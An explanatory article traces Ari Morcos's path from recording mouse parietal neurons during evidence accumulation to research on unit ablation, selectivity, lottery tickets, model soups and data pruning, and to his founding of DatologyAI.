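# Ari Morcos: from neuroscience to machine learning research and DatologyAI

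## Who is Ari Morcos, and what did he study as a neuroscientist?

Ari Morcos is a neuroscientist who became a machine learning researcher and now runs DatologyAI, a company that curates the data other organisations use to train AI models. He recorded brain activity in mice for his doctorate, then worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, before co-founding the company in 2023.

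Morcos studied physiology and neuroscience at the University of California, San Diego, and did research at the Salk Institute, according to his AI Engineer conference speaker profile, *Ari Morcos*. *Ari S. Morcos, PhD*, his entry in Neurotree, a database of who trained whom in science, lists him as a research assistant to Fred "Rusty" Gage at Salk and a co-author of a 2015 paper on how the precursor cells of neurons mature. He was at Harvard from 2011 to 2016 and was a doctoral student of the neurobiologist Christopher Harvey from 2012. His thesis is dated 2 May 2016. He then worked at DeepMind from 2016 to 2018 and at FAIR from 2018 to 2023, where he rose to senior staff research scientist. In September 2023 he founded DatologyAI with Bogdan Gaza and Matthew Leavitt.

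According to a speaker biography on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, Morcos studied the mechanisms underlying neural network computation and function while at FAIR. That description would fit his work on mice almost as well.

### Networks, units and training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple parts, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each part, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

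output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. In many networks for images, a unit applies the same weights across the whole image and produces a grid of outputs called a feature map. Researchers usually count the whole map as one unit.

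A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network receives an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and produces an answer. A formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong the answer is. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the training program moves each weight a small step that way, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the network may do the task very well. But no engineer chose the individual weights, and inspecting them does not explain how the network does the task.

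Generalization is how well a trained network does on examples it wasn't trained on. Researchers measure it by holding some examples back from training. A low loss on the training examples proves little about generalization by itself, because a network with enough weights can memorise them. Such a network could label a thousand training photographs perfectly and do no better than guessing on a thousand new ones.

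### Counting cues in a virtual maze

Neuroscientists face a similar puzzle, but they can observe only some of the cells in a working brain and can't measure the strength of every connection. In his doctoral work, Morcos studied how a population of neurons keeps track of evidence that arrives one piece at a time, until the animal has to decide. He focused on the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in combining sensory evidence into a decision.

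In the traditional account, two groups of neurons compete, one representing "left" and the other "right". Each cue on the left excites the left group, which inhibits the right group, and cues on the right do the reverse. Eventually one group silences the other and the animal turns. Neuroscientists call this a winner-take-all model. In its simplest form, the state of the system is just the balance between the two groups, so two trials with the same net evidence should produce similar neural activity.

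In *History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex*, Morcos and Harvey (2016) tested how far real activity fits that picture. Their mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze on a screen and saw up to six dots on either side. According to *Maze Runners*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, the mice had to turn towards the side with more dots, earned sweetened water for correct turns, and needed about a month of training.

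A virus made neurons in the parietal cortex produce a fluorescent sensor, which lights up when a cell is active. A two-photon microscope, which uses a laser to pick out single cells in living tissue, recorded the light as the mice ran. The study's public dataset, *PPC_2p_evidence_accumulation*, holds 11 recording sessions, and Harvard Medical School puts the total at thousands of neurons, so a typical session would have followed hundreds of cells at once. The analysis depended on seeing many cells at the same moment of the same trial.

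Averaging a neuron's activity over many similar trials is a standard way to remove noise. But it also removes any real difference between the trials, and an animal makes its decision on one trial at a time, so Morcos and Harvey analysed the trials individually. They divided each trial into ten stretches and recorded every neuron's average activity in each stretch. Together, the neurons' averages for a stretch form an activity pattern. They grouped trials with similar patterns, then followed each trial from its group in one stretch to its group in the next. This gave them the probability that a population of neurons in one pattern would move to each of the possible next patterns. A cue has an effect, in this analysis, if it changes those probabilities.

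Each cue changed the pattern of activity across the mouse's neurons, and the change lasted for seconds. Suppose one trial has four left cues followed by two right cues, and another has the two right cues first. The mouse should turn left in both. If the neurons only counted cues, they would finish both trials in the same state. Instead, an early cue altered which patterns were likely to come next, and a later cue then acted on whatever pattern the population had reached. The two trials can therefore go through different patterns and end in distinguishable ones, even though the totals are the same. The mouse's choice on the previous trial also affected which patterns were likely.

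The population's activity still carried information about the accumulated evidence, because a run of left cues gradually pushed it towards patterns that were more common when left cues were ahead. Morcos's thesis, *Population dynamics in parietal cortex during evidence accumulation for decision-making* (2016), adds that successive patterns were largely uncorrelated and often involved mostly different active neurons. A cue did not simply raise the steady activity of a fixed set of cells, as one would expect if a dedicated "left" group tracked the total.

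The thesis links this to reservoir computing, an idea from machine learning. A reservoir is a network whose units feed back into one another, so its state x at each step depends on the new input u and its own previous state: xₜ₊₁ = f(Wxₜ + Uuₜ). The state retains traces of recent inputs for a while, so it acts as a short-term memory without being designed for a particular task. The connections W and U stay fixed, often at random values, and the engineer trains only a simple readout, a weighted sum of the units. The parietal recordings are consistent with such a system but cannot establish that the cortex is one, because imaging activity does not reveal the connections.

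The paper claims that accumulating evidence *need not* require explicit competition between groups of neurons, because a signal for the total can emerge from a more general kind of memory. Competition could still occur elsewhere, for instance in whatever part of the brain reads the parietal activity and commits to a turn. Harvey told Harvard Medical School that the winner-take-all view was "elegant but perhaps somewhat oversimplified", which is about as strong a criticism as the data support. The article quoting him also describes the neurons as keeping an ever-growing record of past events, which goes well beyond the effects the paper measured, which last for seconds and reach into the next trial.

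Harvey's later work is another reason to treat the 2016 paper as weak evidence that mice decide without competition between options. With Wei-Chung Allen Lee and Stefano Panzeri, he led a study of how neurons connect to one another in brain areas important for decisions, again in mice choosing their way through a maze. Neuroscience News summarized the finding in its headline, *Neurons Guide Decisions by Suppressing Alternatives*. Such suppression is what competition would look like in the wiring between neurons. Both results can be true, since a circuit can contain inhibition between rival options and still pass through many different patterns for the same total evidence.

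### What later recordings found

Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2017) published the first objection to Morcos and Harvey's 2016 study. In *Fronto-parietal Cortical Circuits Encode Accumulated Evidence with a Diversity of Timescales*, they pointed out that the study had not evaluated how neurons responded to individual pulses of evidence, or exactly what each population state encoded. The objection is fair, because when evidence arrives continuously, a neuron that stores the total and one that only contributes briefly to a shared memory can show the same gradual rise in activity. A single brief pulse distinguishes them, since the storing neuron's activity should rise and stay high, while the other neuron may respond late or only for a moment.

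Scott and colleagues ran that test in seven rats, which watched flashes from a left and a right lamp and earned water for turning to the side with more flashes. After a flash, the average activity of all the neurons stepped up and stayed up, but most individual neurons did not follow this pattern. Their responses were often brief and came at different delays, and they were rich enough to represent the running total only when combined. The experiment filled the gap and supported the general picture of 2016, in which a population of neurons holds the memory while the individual cells active in it change.

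Scott and colleagues' study was not a replication, though. Of the 151 parietal neurons they imaged, only 38 were significantly active during the task, and 15 of those tracked the evidence. They saw about ten labelled neurons at a time, too few to sort whole-population patterns as Morcos and Harvey had done. The parietal cells also predicted the rat's upcoming choice poorly, while cells in a frontal region did much better. *Amplitude modulations of cortical sensory responses in pulsatile evidence accumulation* (2020) describes cells in mice that respond in time with single cues. The size of these responses varies with the context, including the animal's upcoming choice, so even the reaction to one cue is not a fixed quantity that the brain could simply add up.

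Krumin, Lee and colleagues raised a different and arguably more serious challenge in *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex* (2018). They found that a mouse's position and heading in a virtual maze closely predicted the activity of its parietal neurons. Using the decision in place of heading made the predictions worse, and adding the decision to heading improved them only slightly. The two cue orders could lead mice to take different paths. A mouse that sees four left cues first may start to drift left early, while one that sees two right cues first may not. Their parietal activity would then differ because their paths differ, even without a memory of the cues. Krumin and colleagues used another task, so they did not show that this happened in the 2016 experiment. Others can check, because the public data from that experiment include the animals' sideways speed along with the neural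 activity.

Some researchers have gone on finding something much closer to a classical accumulator. DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, modelled rats that listened to clicks from the left and the right. They assumed that all the neurons in a region follow one hidden number a, the evidence so far, which changes over time as

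da = λa·dt + Δ(t)·dt + noise

where Δ(t) is the difference between right and left clicks at that moment. If λ is zero, the animal adds up the clicks perfectly. If it is negative, old evidence leaks away, and if it is positive, early clicks count for more than late ones. The model did find graded accumulation in the parietal cortex, but a weaker form than in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. For a typical parietal neuron it explained 68% of the variation in average activity over the trial, against 87% in the striatum and 91% in a frontal region. The parietal result rests on 25 neurons from three rats, never more than two recorded at once, and DePasquale and colleagues had selected the neurons because their activity differed with the choice. Data of this kind cannot show whether the whole population takes different routes to the same total.

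*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024) describes simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the lateral intraparietal cortex, part of the parietal lobe, as monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The study found that a weighted sum of the neurons' activity behaved like accumulating evidence on individual decisions, and that this signal came from a small subset of the cells.

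This can be consistent with Morcos and Harvey's findings. If the activity of N neurons is a list r, and the evidence signal is a weighted sum, a = w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N, then infinitely many lists r give the same value of a. A population can therefore pass through many distinguishable patterns at the same level of evidence, as in the mice, while a fixed weighted sum still gives the total, as in the monkeys. Researchers still dispute whether the other differences between the patterns store the order of the cues, reflect the animal's own movement, or have little function. The experiments also used different species and tasks, with monkeys judging dots and mice steering through a maze.

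Researchers also disagree about where the brain adds up evidence. Zhang, Yin and Yang (2022), in *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex*, designed a task in which the animal first had to work out how much each stimulus counted as evidence. They found that the early part of the parietal response reflected this conversion and a later part reflected the growing total, and concluded that the region accumulates the evidence itself. Pinto, Tank and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, favour the view that several areas share the work. They briefly silenced many areas of the cortex in mice that were accumulating evidence in virtual reality, and found that visual areas at the back matter over shorter periods than frontal areas, with the parietal cortex in between.

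Morcos remained a co-author on papers from this line of work after he left for industry. Valente, Pica and colleagues (2021) reused the 2016 recordings in *Correlations enhance the behavioral readout of neural population activity in association cortex* to study correlations, the tendency of neurons to vary together from trial to trial. The correlations were stronger when the mice chose correctly, even though they make the population's information partly redundant, apparently because consistent signals are easier for the rest of the brain to act on. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) switched off areas of the mouse cortex in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* and showed that the parietal cortex is one of three regions an animal needs for accurate decisions in a maze task that relies on memory. The 2016 imaging could not have shown this because it recorded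 neurons without disturbing them.

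## What did he find out about how neural networks work?

At DeepMind, Morcos applied a method from neuroscience to artificial networks. Neuroscientists can learn what a brain area does by silencing it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. The same experiment is far easier on an artificial network, where a researcher can switch off any unit, switch it back on and try the next one. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos and his DeepMind colleagues David Barrett, Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick used this method to study why some networks generalize while others only memorize their training examples. They used "single direction" to mean the activity of one unit, or of a weighted combination of units.

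### Switching units off

They used three kinds of network: a small one that read handwritten digits from a dataset called MNIST, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Switching off part of a network to see how much its performance suffers is called ablation, and it went as follows:

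1. Train the network and measure its accuracy.
2. Pick a unit at random and hold its output at zero, whatever the input.
3. Measure the accuracy again, without any retraining.
4. Leave that unit off, switch off another, and continue until the network is only guessing.
5. Repeat with the units in other random orders, and average the results.

This gives a curve of accuracy against the share of units switched off. If the curve falls quickly, the network depends heavily on a few directions. The area under the curve summarizes the network's robustness in one number. The results depend somewhat on switching units off by setting their activity to zero, because holding a unit at its average activity did more damage.

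Morcos and his co-authors trained networks to memorise by shuffling the labels of some or all of the training images, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". A network can get such a label right only by remembering the image. All the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on their own training images, but those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner as the researchers switched off units. Adding random noise to every unit had a similar effect. They proposed that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a unit picked at random is more likely to hold something the network needs.

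Shuffled labels are artificial, so the team also trained 200 networks of identical design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The five that generalized worst were more fragile under ablation than the five that generalized best. This is good evidence that fragility and poor generalization go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data and their learning rate (the size of each training step), and the learning rate could affect both fragility and generalization.

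The link might still be useful, since ablation on the training data could show how well a network generalizes without held-out examples. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with various settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. When the team drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, that setting was the best only 13% of the time but among the best five 83% of the time. They called this a proof of principle and left harder datasets to later work.

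### Are selective units important?

Researchers in both fields had long paid special attention to units that respond to one recognisable thing. Morcos and his co-authors borrowed an index from neuroscience to measure how strongly a unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

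Switching off the most selective units didn't hurt the networks most, as it should have if those units did the important work. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from its ablation was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, though nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that interpreting networks through such units "may be misleading". They acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score, and that they had not tested selectivity for features such as textures or shapes.

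The result fits what Morcos had seen in mice, where the information about a decision lay in the pattern across many neurons. But it depends on measuring a unit's importance by overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba objected to this measure. They switched off single units in networks that recognise objects or places. Switching off a unit that responded to beds in a place network lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

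Both can be true because the network sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place, so a 23-point loss on one of them lowers the overall average by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, switching off the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Switching off selective units tended to cause the largest drops in the worst-hit class.

The worst-hit of 365 classes could look bad by chance alone, so Zhou and his co-authors also ablated random combinations of units as a comparison. These did less damage to their worst-hit class than real units did. The team also confirmed the 2018 finding that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, and described the two results as compatible, which seems right. But their experiments undercut the advice to distrust selective units, because someone who wants to know how a network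 recognises bedrooms should look at the bed unit.

### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation has a further weakness. If several units carry the same information, then removing any one of them does little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. At Facebook's AI laboratory, Morcos and Matthew Leavitt, later his co-founder at DatologyAI, therefore changed selectivity while the network was still learning. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss:

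loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

Training reduces the loss, so a positive α pushes units to be more selective and a negative α less. With α at −1, a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had average selectivity of 0.22 instead of 0.35, and its test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10 they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing test accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried.

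The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination with the highest selectivity and found that its selectivity fell too, so such a shift explains at most part of the result. Because they changed selectivity directly, their results are stronger evidence than the 2018 correlations. But they studied only image classifiers and selectivity for whole classes. They also measured overall accuracy, so their results don't refute Zhou's point about particular classes.

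In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Omkar Ranadive, Nikhil Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and Stéphane Deny studied the course of training to find out why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then dropped over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

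The team then penalised selectivity very strongly in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. The penalty did lasting damage to accuracy if it was applied from the beginning, but made little difference if it started at the end of the first epoch. The selective units in a finished network therefore seem to be left over from an early stage when they were useful. Why they help at that stage is unknown, but the team suggests that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. Even then, the selective units were not the most important ones, since switching off random units in those layers did more harm than switching off selective ones at every epoch.

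This qualifies the title of the 2020 paper, because selectivity was harmful or superfluous only after the network had got started.

### Single units in language models

By the 2020s, many researchers studying the inside of language models had stopped analyzing them neuron by neuron ("neuron" is their usual word for a unit). They assumed that concepts are spread across many neurons, and trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to re-express a network's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly while the others were held at their average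 activity, and sparse autoencoder features did no better.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used ten million pieces of text to search the same family of model for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. One group of six makes the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions drastically, but removing any one of them did almost no damage. The predictions also stayed largely intact when the researchers kept only those six and four others, out of 86,016 neurons in the same layers. Those four rank among the most important neurons for more than a fifth of all texts.

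That is the redundancy Leavitt and Morcos had warned about, and it helps to settle the older dispute. The 2018 measurement has held up well, in that a single unit seldom matters much to the whole network. The warning against interpreting individual units now looks too broad, because small groups of them can do a recognisable job. It is unclear how much of a model works this way. Shilov and his co-authors could explain at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of new texts, and at least twelve layers' contributions for 3.3%. The rest of the model's work may be spread more widely, or their search may have missed it.

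*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still uses the experiments of Morcos and Zhou as points of comparison, but it studies individual weights instead of units. It tests whether the largest weights account for most of a network's accuracy.

### Lottery tickets, blind agents and model soups

At FAIR, Morcos also studied the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed. It holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well by itself. To find such a "winning ticket", researchers train the network, delete the smallest 20% of its weights, return the rest to their values from near the start of training, and repeat. Thirty rounds leave 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, of the weights. Morcos later told Imbue, in *Ari Morcos, DatologyAI*, that deleting small weights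 works because each contributes little to its unit's sum, so the output barely changes. Since the search takes so much computation, Morcos, Haonan Yu, Michela Paganini and Yuandong Tian tested whether a ticket found on one dataset works on another, in *One ticket to win them all* (2019). They tried six image datasets and two network designs. Tickets from the largest datasets performed nearly as well as tickets made for the target dataset itself, and one design lost only a little accuracy with 99.9% of its weights gone. The variety of the data mattered as well as its size. Tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better than tickets from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images but a tenth of the classes. All the data were natural images, and a ticket fits only the design it came from.

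Another project came closer to his doctoral work on mice in mazes. For *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans led a team of Manolis Savva, Irfan Essa, Stefan Lee, Morcos and Dhruv Batra that trained software agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own movement, and had a general-purpose memory with no built-in map. They reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in unfamiliar houses, along paths that scored 62.9% for efficiency against the shortest route. The team then gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which took shortcuts and scored 85.0%. A second agent with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower, so the memory accounts for only part of the improvement. A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory, with an average overlap of 32.5% with the true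 one, against 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent. The team found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that could see. Wijmans told Georgia Tech (2023) that the result showed their hypothesis was true, "or at the very least along the right direction". The paper won one of four Outstanding Paper Awards at ICLR that year, and Wang (2023), in *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*, praised its rigour in separating the research questions.

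Model soups are the most practical of these results. To adapt a large model to a task, engineers usually fine-tune it (train it further) many times with different settings and keep only the best version. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) instead averaged the weights of several versions into one model, the "soup". Mitchell Wortsman led the team of eleven, which included Morcos, Gabriel Ilharco, Simon Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt. Their main recipe goes through the versions from best to worst and adds each one to the average only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. With 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, the best single version scored 80.38% on ImageNet and the soup 81.03%. Averaging all 72 without selection gave only 79.97%. A soup made from a larger model reached 90.94%, a record at the time, compared with 90.78% for that model's best single version.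 The gains are small, but they come from models already trained, and a soup takes no more compute to run than one model.

### Weight averaging since 2022

Researchers had already averaged the weights of snapshots from a single training run when Wortsman and his co-authors extended the idea to separate runs in 2022. The method has since spread from image models to language models, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents weight averaging as the most basic way to merge models. *Souper-Model* (2025) describes a version that chooses a specialist model for each category of a benchmark and averages these models in unequal proportions. This version set a record on a test of how well language models call external software functions. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) applies the idea before fine-tuning, combining averages from several branches of a language model's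 training.

Fine-tuned versions of one model start from the same weights and usually stay close enough for their average to work, but averaging generally fails for models trained separately from scratch. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), soups of separately pre-trained language models scored close to random guessing, while soups made after continued training of an existing model slightly beat the usual alternative of running all the models and combining their answers. Soups of very large models are also expensive to make, because soups work best with many varied versions, each needing its own training run. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes later methods that need only two fine-tuned versions, or even one.

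## Why did he turn from model design to training data?

Morcos was also trying to design better models. By his own count, he spent six years on inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model's design that favour some solutions over others before any training. He recalls in Latent Space's *Better Data is All You Need* (2025) that around 2020 several of his papers led to the same conclusion, that data mattered far more than design. In 2024 he told Imbue that inductive biases "consistently just get washed out by data".

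In both interviews he links this to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that make good use of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human design. Morcos concluded that he could usefully work on either faster chips or better data, and he chose data because he wasn't a hardware engineer.

He was also frustrated with his own results. He told Latent Space that perhaps 30 of his papers explained why some property of a network was good or bad, but that he had used the explanation to improve a network in only three or four. Often the property was correlated with good performance but didn't cause it. He thinks understanding data leads to improvements much more directly, because anyone who knows that a model learns nothing from an example can remove that example.

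The field had also changed. In the 2010s, a typical image network trained many times over on about a million pictures, each labelled by a person. Then researchers learned to train large models without labels, by having the model predict parts of the data from other parts. Morcos places this shift to self-supervised learning in 2019. Datasets grew to trillions of unchecked words from the web, with a great deal of repetition.

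### An image model that could unlearn its design

His usual example is *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), an attempt to combine two kinds of image network. In a convolutional network, each unit processes only a small area of the image at a time. This builds in a preference for local patterns that training cannot remove. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to combine through a mechanism called attention. It is more flexible but needs more data.

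ConViT, whose co-authors included Morcos and Leavitt, is a vision transformer that starts out behaving much like a convolutional network. In ten of its twelve layers, the weight that one patch gives to another is a mixture:

attention = (1 − g) × (weight based on content) + g × (weight based on position)

At the start, the position term makes each part of the layer take information from one neighbouring location, so nine parts together cover a 3 × 3 square. This is a soft inductive bias, because training can then change which locations each part uses and can lower g until position has almost no effect.

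The team compared ConViT with DeiT, a similar transformer without the built-in preference, by training both on different fractions of ImageNet. They made more passes over the smaller fractions so that every model processed the same total number of images.

| Share of ImageNet used | DeiT accuracy | ConViT accuracy | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 37% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 24% |
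| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 12% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 5% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 2% |

The advantage shrinks quickly, as Morcos says. He also told Latent Space that the bias becomes mildly harmful past about a million examples, but these results don't show that. ConViT was still ahead when trained on all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. He described the setting as self-supervised, but these models learned from labels, so he may have been thinking partly of another experiment.

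The ConViT in the table also had more weights than its rival (27 million against 22 million) and a new type of layer, so the table doesn't show the effect of the bias alone. A separate test of a larger ConViT isolates the bias better. When d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the new layers but removed the convolutional starting point, accuracy fell by 2.8 points with a tenth of the data and by 0.8 points with all of it. Training alone also undid much of the bias. The average g fell in every layer and reached about zero in layers six to ten, although some parts of the first five layers kept relying on position. These results are decent evidence that inductive biases matter less as data grows, but weak evidence for the stronger claim he sometimes makes, that they don't matter at all at enough scale.

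### The price of a lower error

If data matters most, the obvious plan is to collect more of it. Scaling laws show why that gets expensive. In many experiments, a model's error falls with the number of training examples P roughly as

E = c·P^(−ν)

where c and ν are constants that researchers estimate from the results. To halve E, P^(−ν) has to halve, so P has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/ν). That factor is 4 if ν is 0.5, and 1,024 if ν is 0.1. The second case is realistic. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, cite an exponent of 0.095 for a large language model, at which ten times the data lowers the loss by only about a fifth. For machine translation they cite exponents between 0.35 and 0.48, so halving the loss there takes roughly four to seven times the data.

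Exponential decay would require far fewer examples. If E = c·e^(−P/k), each halving of the error takes the same number of extra examples, k·ln 2, however low the error already is. Suppose a model has an error of 8% after 10,000 examples. Under a power law with ν = 0.5, it needs 40,000 examples to reach 4% and 160,000 to reach 2%. Under exponential decay, if each halving takes 10,000 more examples, it needs 20,000 and 30,000.

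Morcos objects that the standard scaling laws assume randomly drawn data. A random example from a large dataset probably resembles something the model has already seen, so the model learns less from each new example than from the one before. Choosing the examples might prevent this.

### Beyond neural scaling laws

Ben Sorscher and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, Robert Geirhos of the University of Tübingen, and Shashank Shekhar and Morcos of FAIR worked out this idea in the 2022 paper. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and Morcos calls it the foundational paper for DatologyAI.

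They began with a case simple enough to solve mathematically. A "teacher", a single artificial unit with N fixed weights T, labels random inputs x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of T·x. A "student" of the same form has to recover the teacher's rule from P labelled examples. With random examples its error falls in proportion to N/P, a power law with ν = 1. Data pruning, which means removing the training examples that teach a model least, works as follows in this setting:

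1. Train a probe student briefly, giving it weights J.
2. Compute each example's margin, m = J·(yx), where y is its label. A large margin means that the example lies well on the correct side of the probe's dividing line and is easy. A small margin means it is hard.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, normally the hardest.
4. Train a new student on those alone.

Keeping the hard examples worked better only when data was plentiful. Examples near the dividing line show exactly where it runs, which is useful once the student has learned its rough direction. With few examples, the student hasn't learned even the rough direction, and training on borderline cases makes it overfit. Easy examples then work better because they show the coarse outline. The team found the same switch when they trained an 18-layer image network on subsets of CIFAR-10. Earlier pruning studies had probably missed it because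 they started from large datasets.

The fraction of examples to keep, f, also depends on the size of the original dataset. If f is fixed, the error first falls exponentially but then follows the same power law as with random selection. For the error to keep falling exponentially, f has to shrink as the original dataset grows. Each example kept then still provides a roughly constant amount of information about the teacher's rule, whereas random examples would provide less and less.

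All this assumes that the probe ranks the examples perfectly. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, then with enough data, keeping less than 24% of it brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Past that point the error follows a power law again.

The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. In each case, error fell faster than a power law over part of the range, when the original dataset was large and the pruning aggressive. On SVHN, they also reproduced the effect of a poor ranking. Error fell no faster than a power law when the network that chose the examples had trained for only 4 passes over the data, but it fell faster when that network had trained for 40. Pruning also helped with fine-tuning. A vision transformer already trained on a larger version of ImageNet learned CIFAR-10 as well from a tenth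 of the images as from all of them.

So the method depends on having a good measure of which examples are hard. The team compared eight existing measures on ImageNet, including:

- EL2N, the average size of the error that several briefly trained networks make on an example
- forgetting, how often a network learns an example and then gets it wrong again
- memorization, how much likelier a network is to label an example correctly if it was in the training set

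Most of the measures beat random selection, but only a few could match the results of training on the full dataset while using about 80% of it. Memorization was among the best, but it takes a lot of computation. All the measures made rare classes even rarer, which hurt accuracy, so the team had to partly rebalance the classes.

These measures also all need labels, which most web data lacks, so the team designed one that doesn't. They used a self-supervised network to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar images getting similar numbers. They then grouped the embeddings into clusters and scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. Images near a centre are typical and often redundant, while distant ones are unusual. The measure took little compute and performed as well as memorization as long as at least 70–80% of the data was kept.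 It let the team discard 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy, and the number of clusters could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting the result.

### Did it change the exponent?

Morcos (2026) summarized the paper in a conference talk, *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, by saying that if you choose data correctly, "You can change the exponent." This oversimplifies the theory. When a fixed share of the data survives pruning, the exponent ν stays the same in the long run and only c improves. With a perfect ranking and ever more aggressive pruning, the curve becomes exponential, so it no longer has a power-law exponent to change. With an imperfect ranking, as is realistic, the exponential part ends. The experiments show faster-than-power-law improvement over a limited range, on datasets of at most about a million images.

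The exponential curve also includes only the examples that survive pruning. Someone still has to collect a much larger dataset and score all of it. That work can be worthwhile if many models then use the pruned dataset. Sorscher and colleagues proposed this kind of reuse under the name "foundation datasets".

Morcos doesn't need the stronger claim, because better selection could save a lot of money even if the exponent stayed the same. When ν is 0.1, lowering c by 7% is worth about as much as doubling the data, because (1/0.93)^10 ≈ 2. He was also more careful when he spoke to Latent Space, saying that the proof covers only perceptrons (single units like the teacher and student) and that the paper's measures "got us one step there".

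### Pruning the web

ImageNet was a hard test for pruning in one respect, because people had already cleaned it. Web data has much more to remove. In Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Algorithmic Data Curation*, Morcos separates semantic duplicates, such as one product photo that two shops have cropped differently, from semantic redundancy, such as photos of two golden retrievers in different parks. A dataset needs only one copy of a duplicate, but it needs some redundancy because a model that has seen only one golden retriever won't recognise another. He says a model needs more pictures of dogs than of elephants, because dogs vary much more in appearance.

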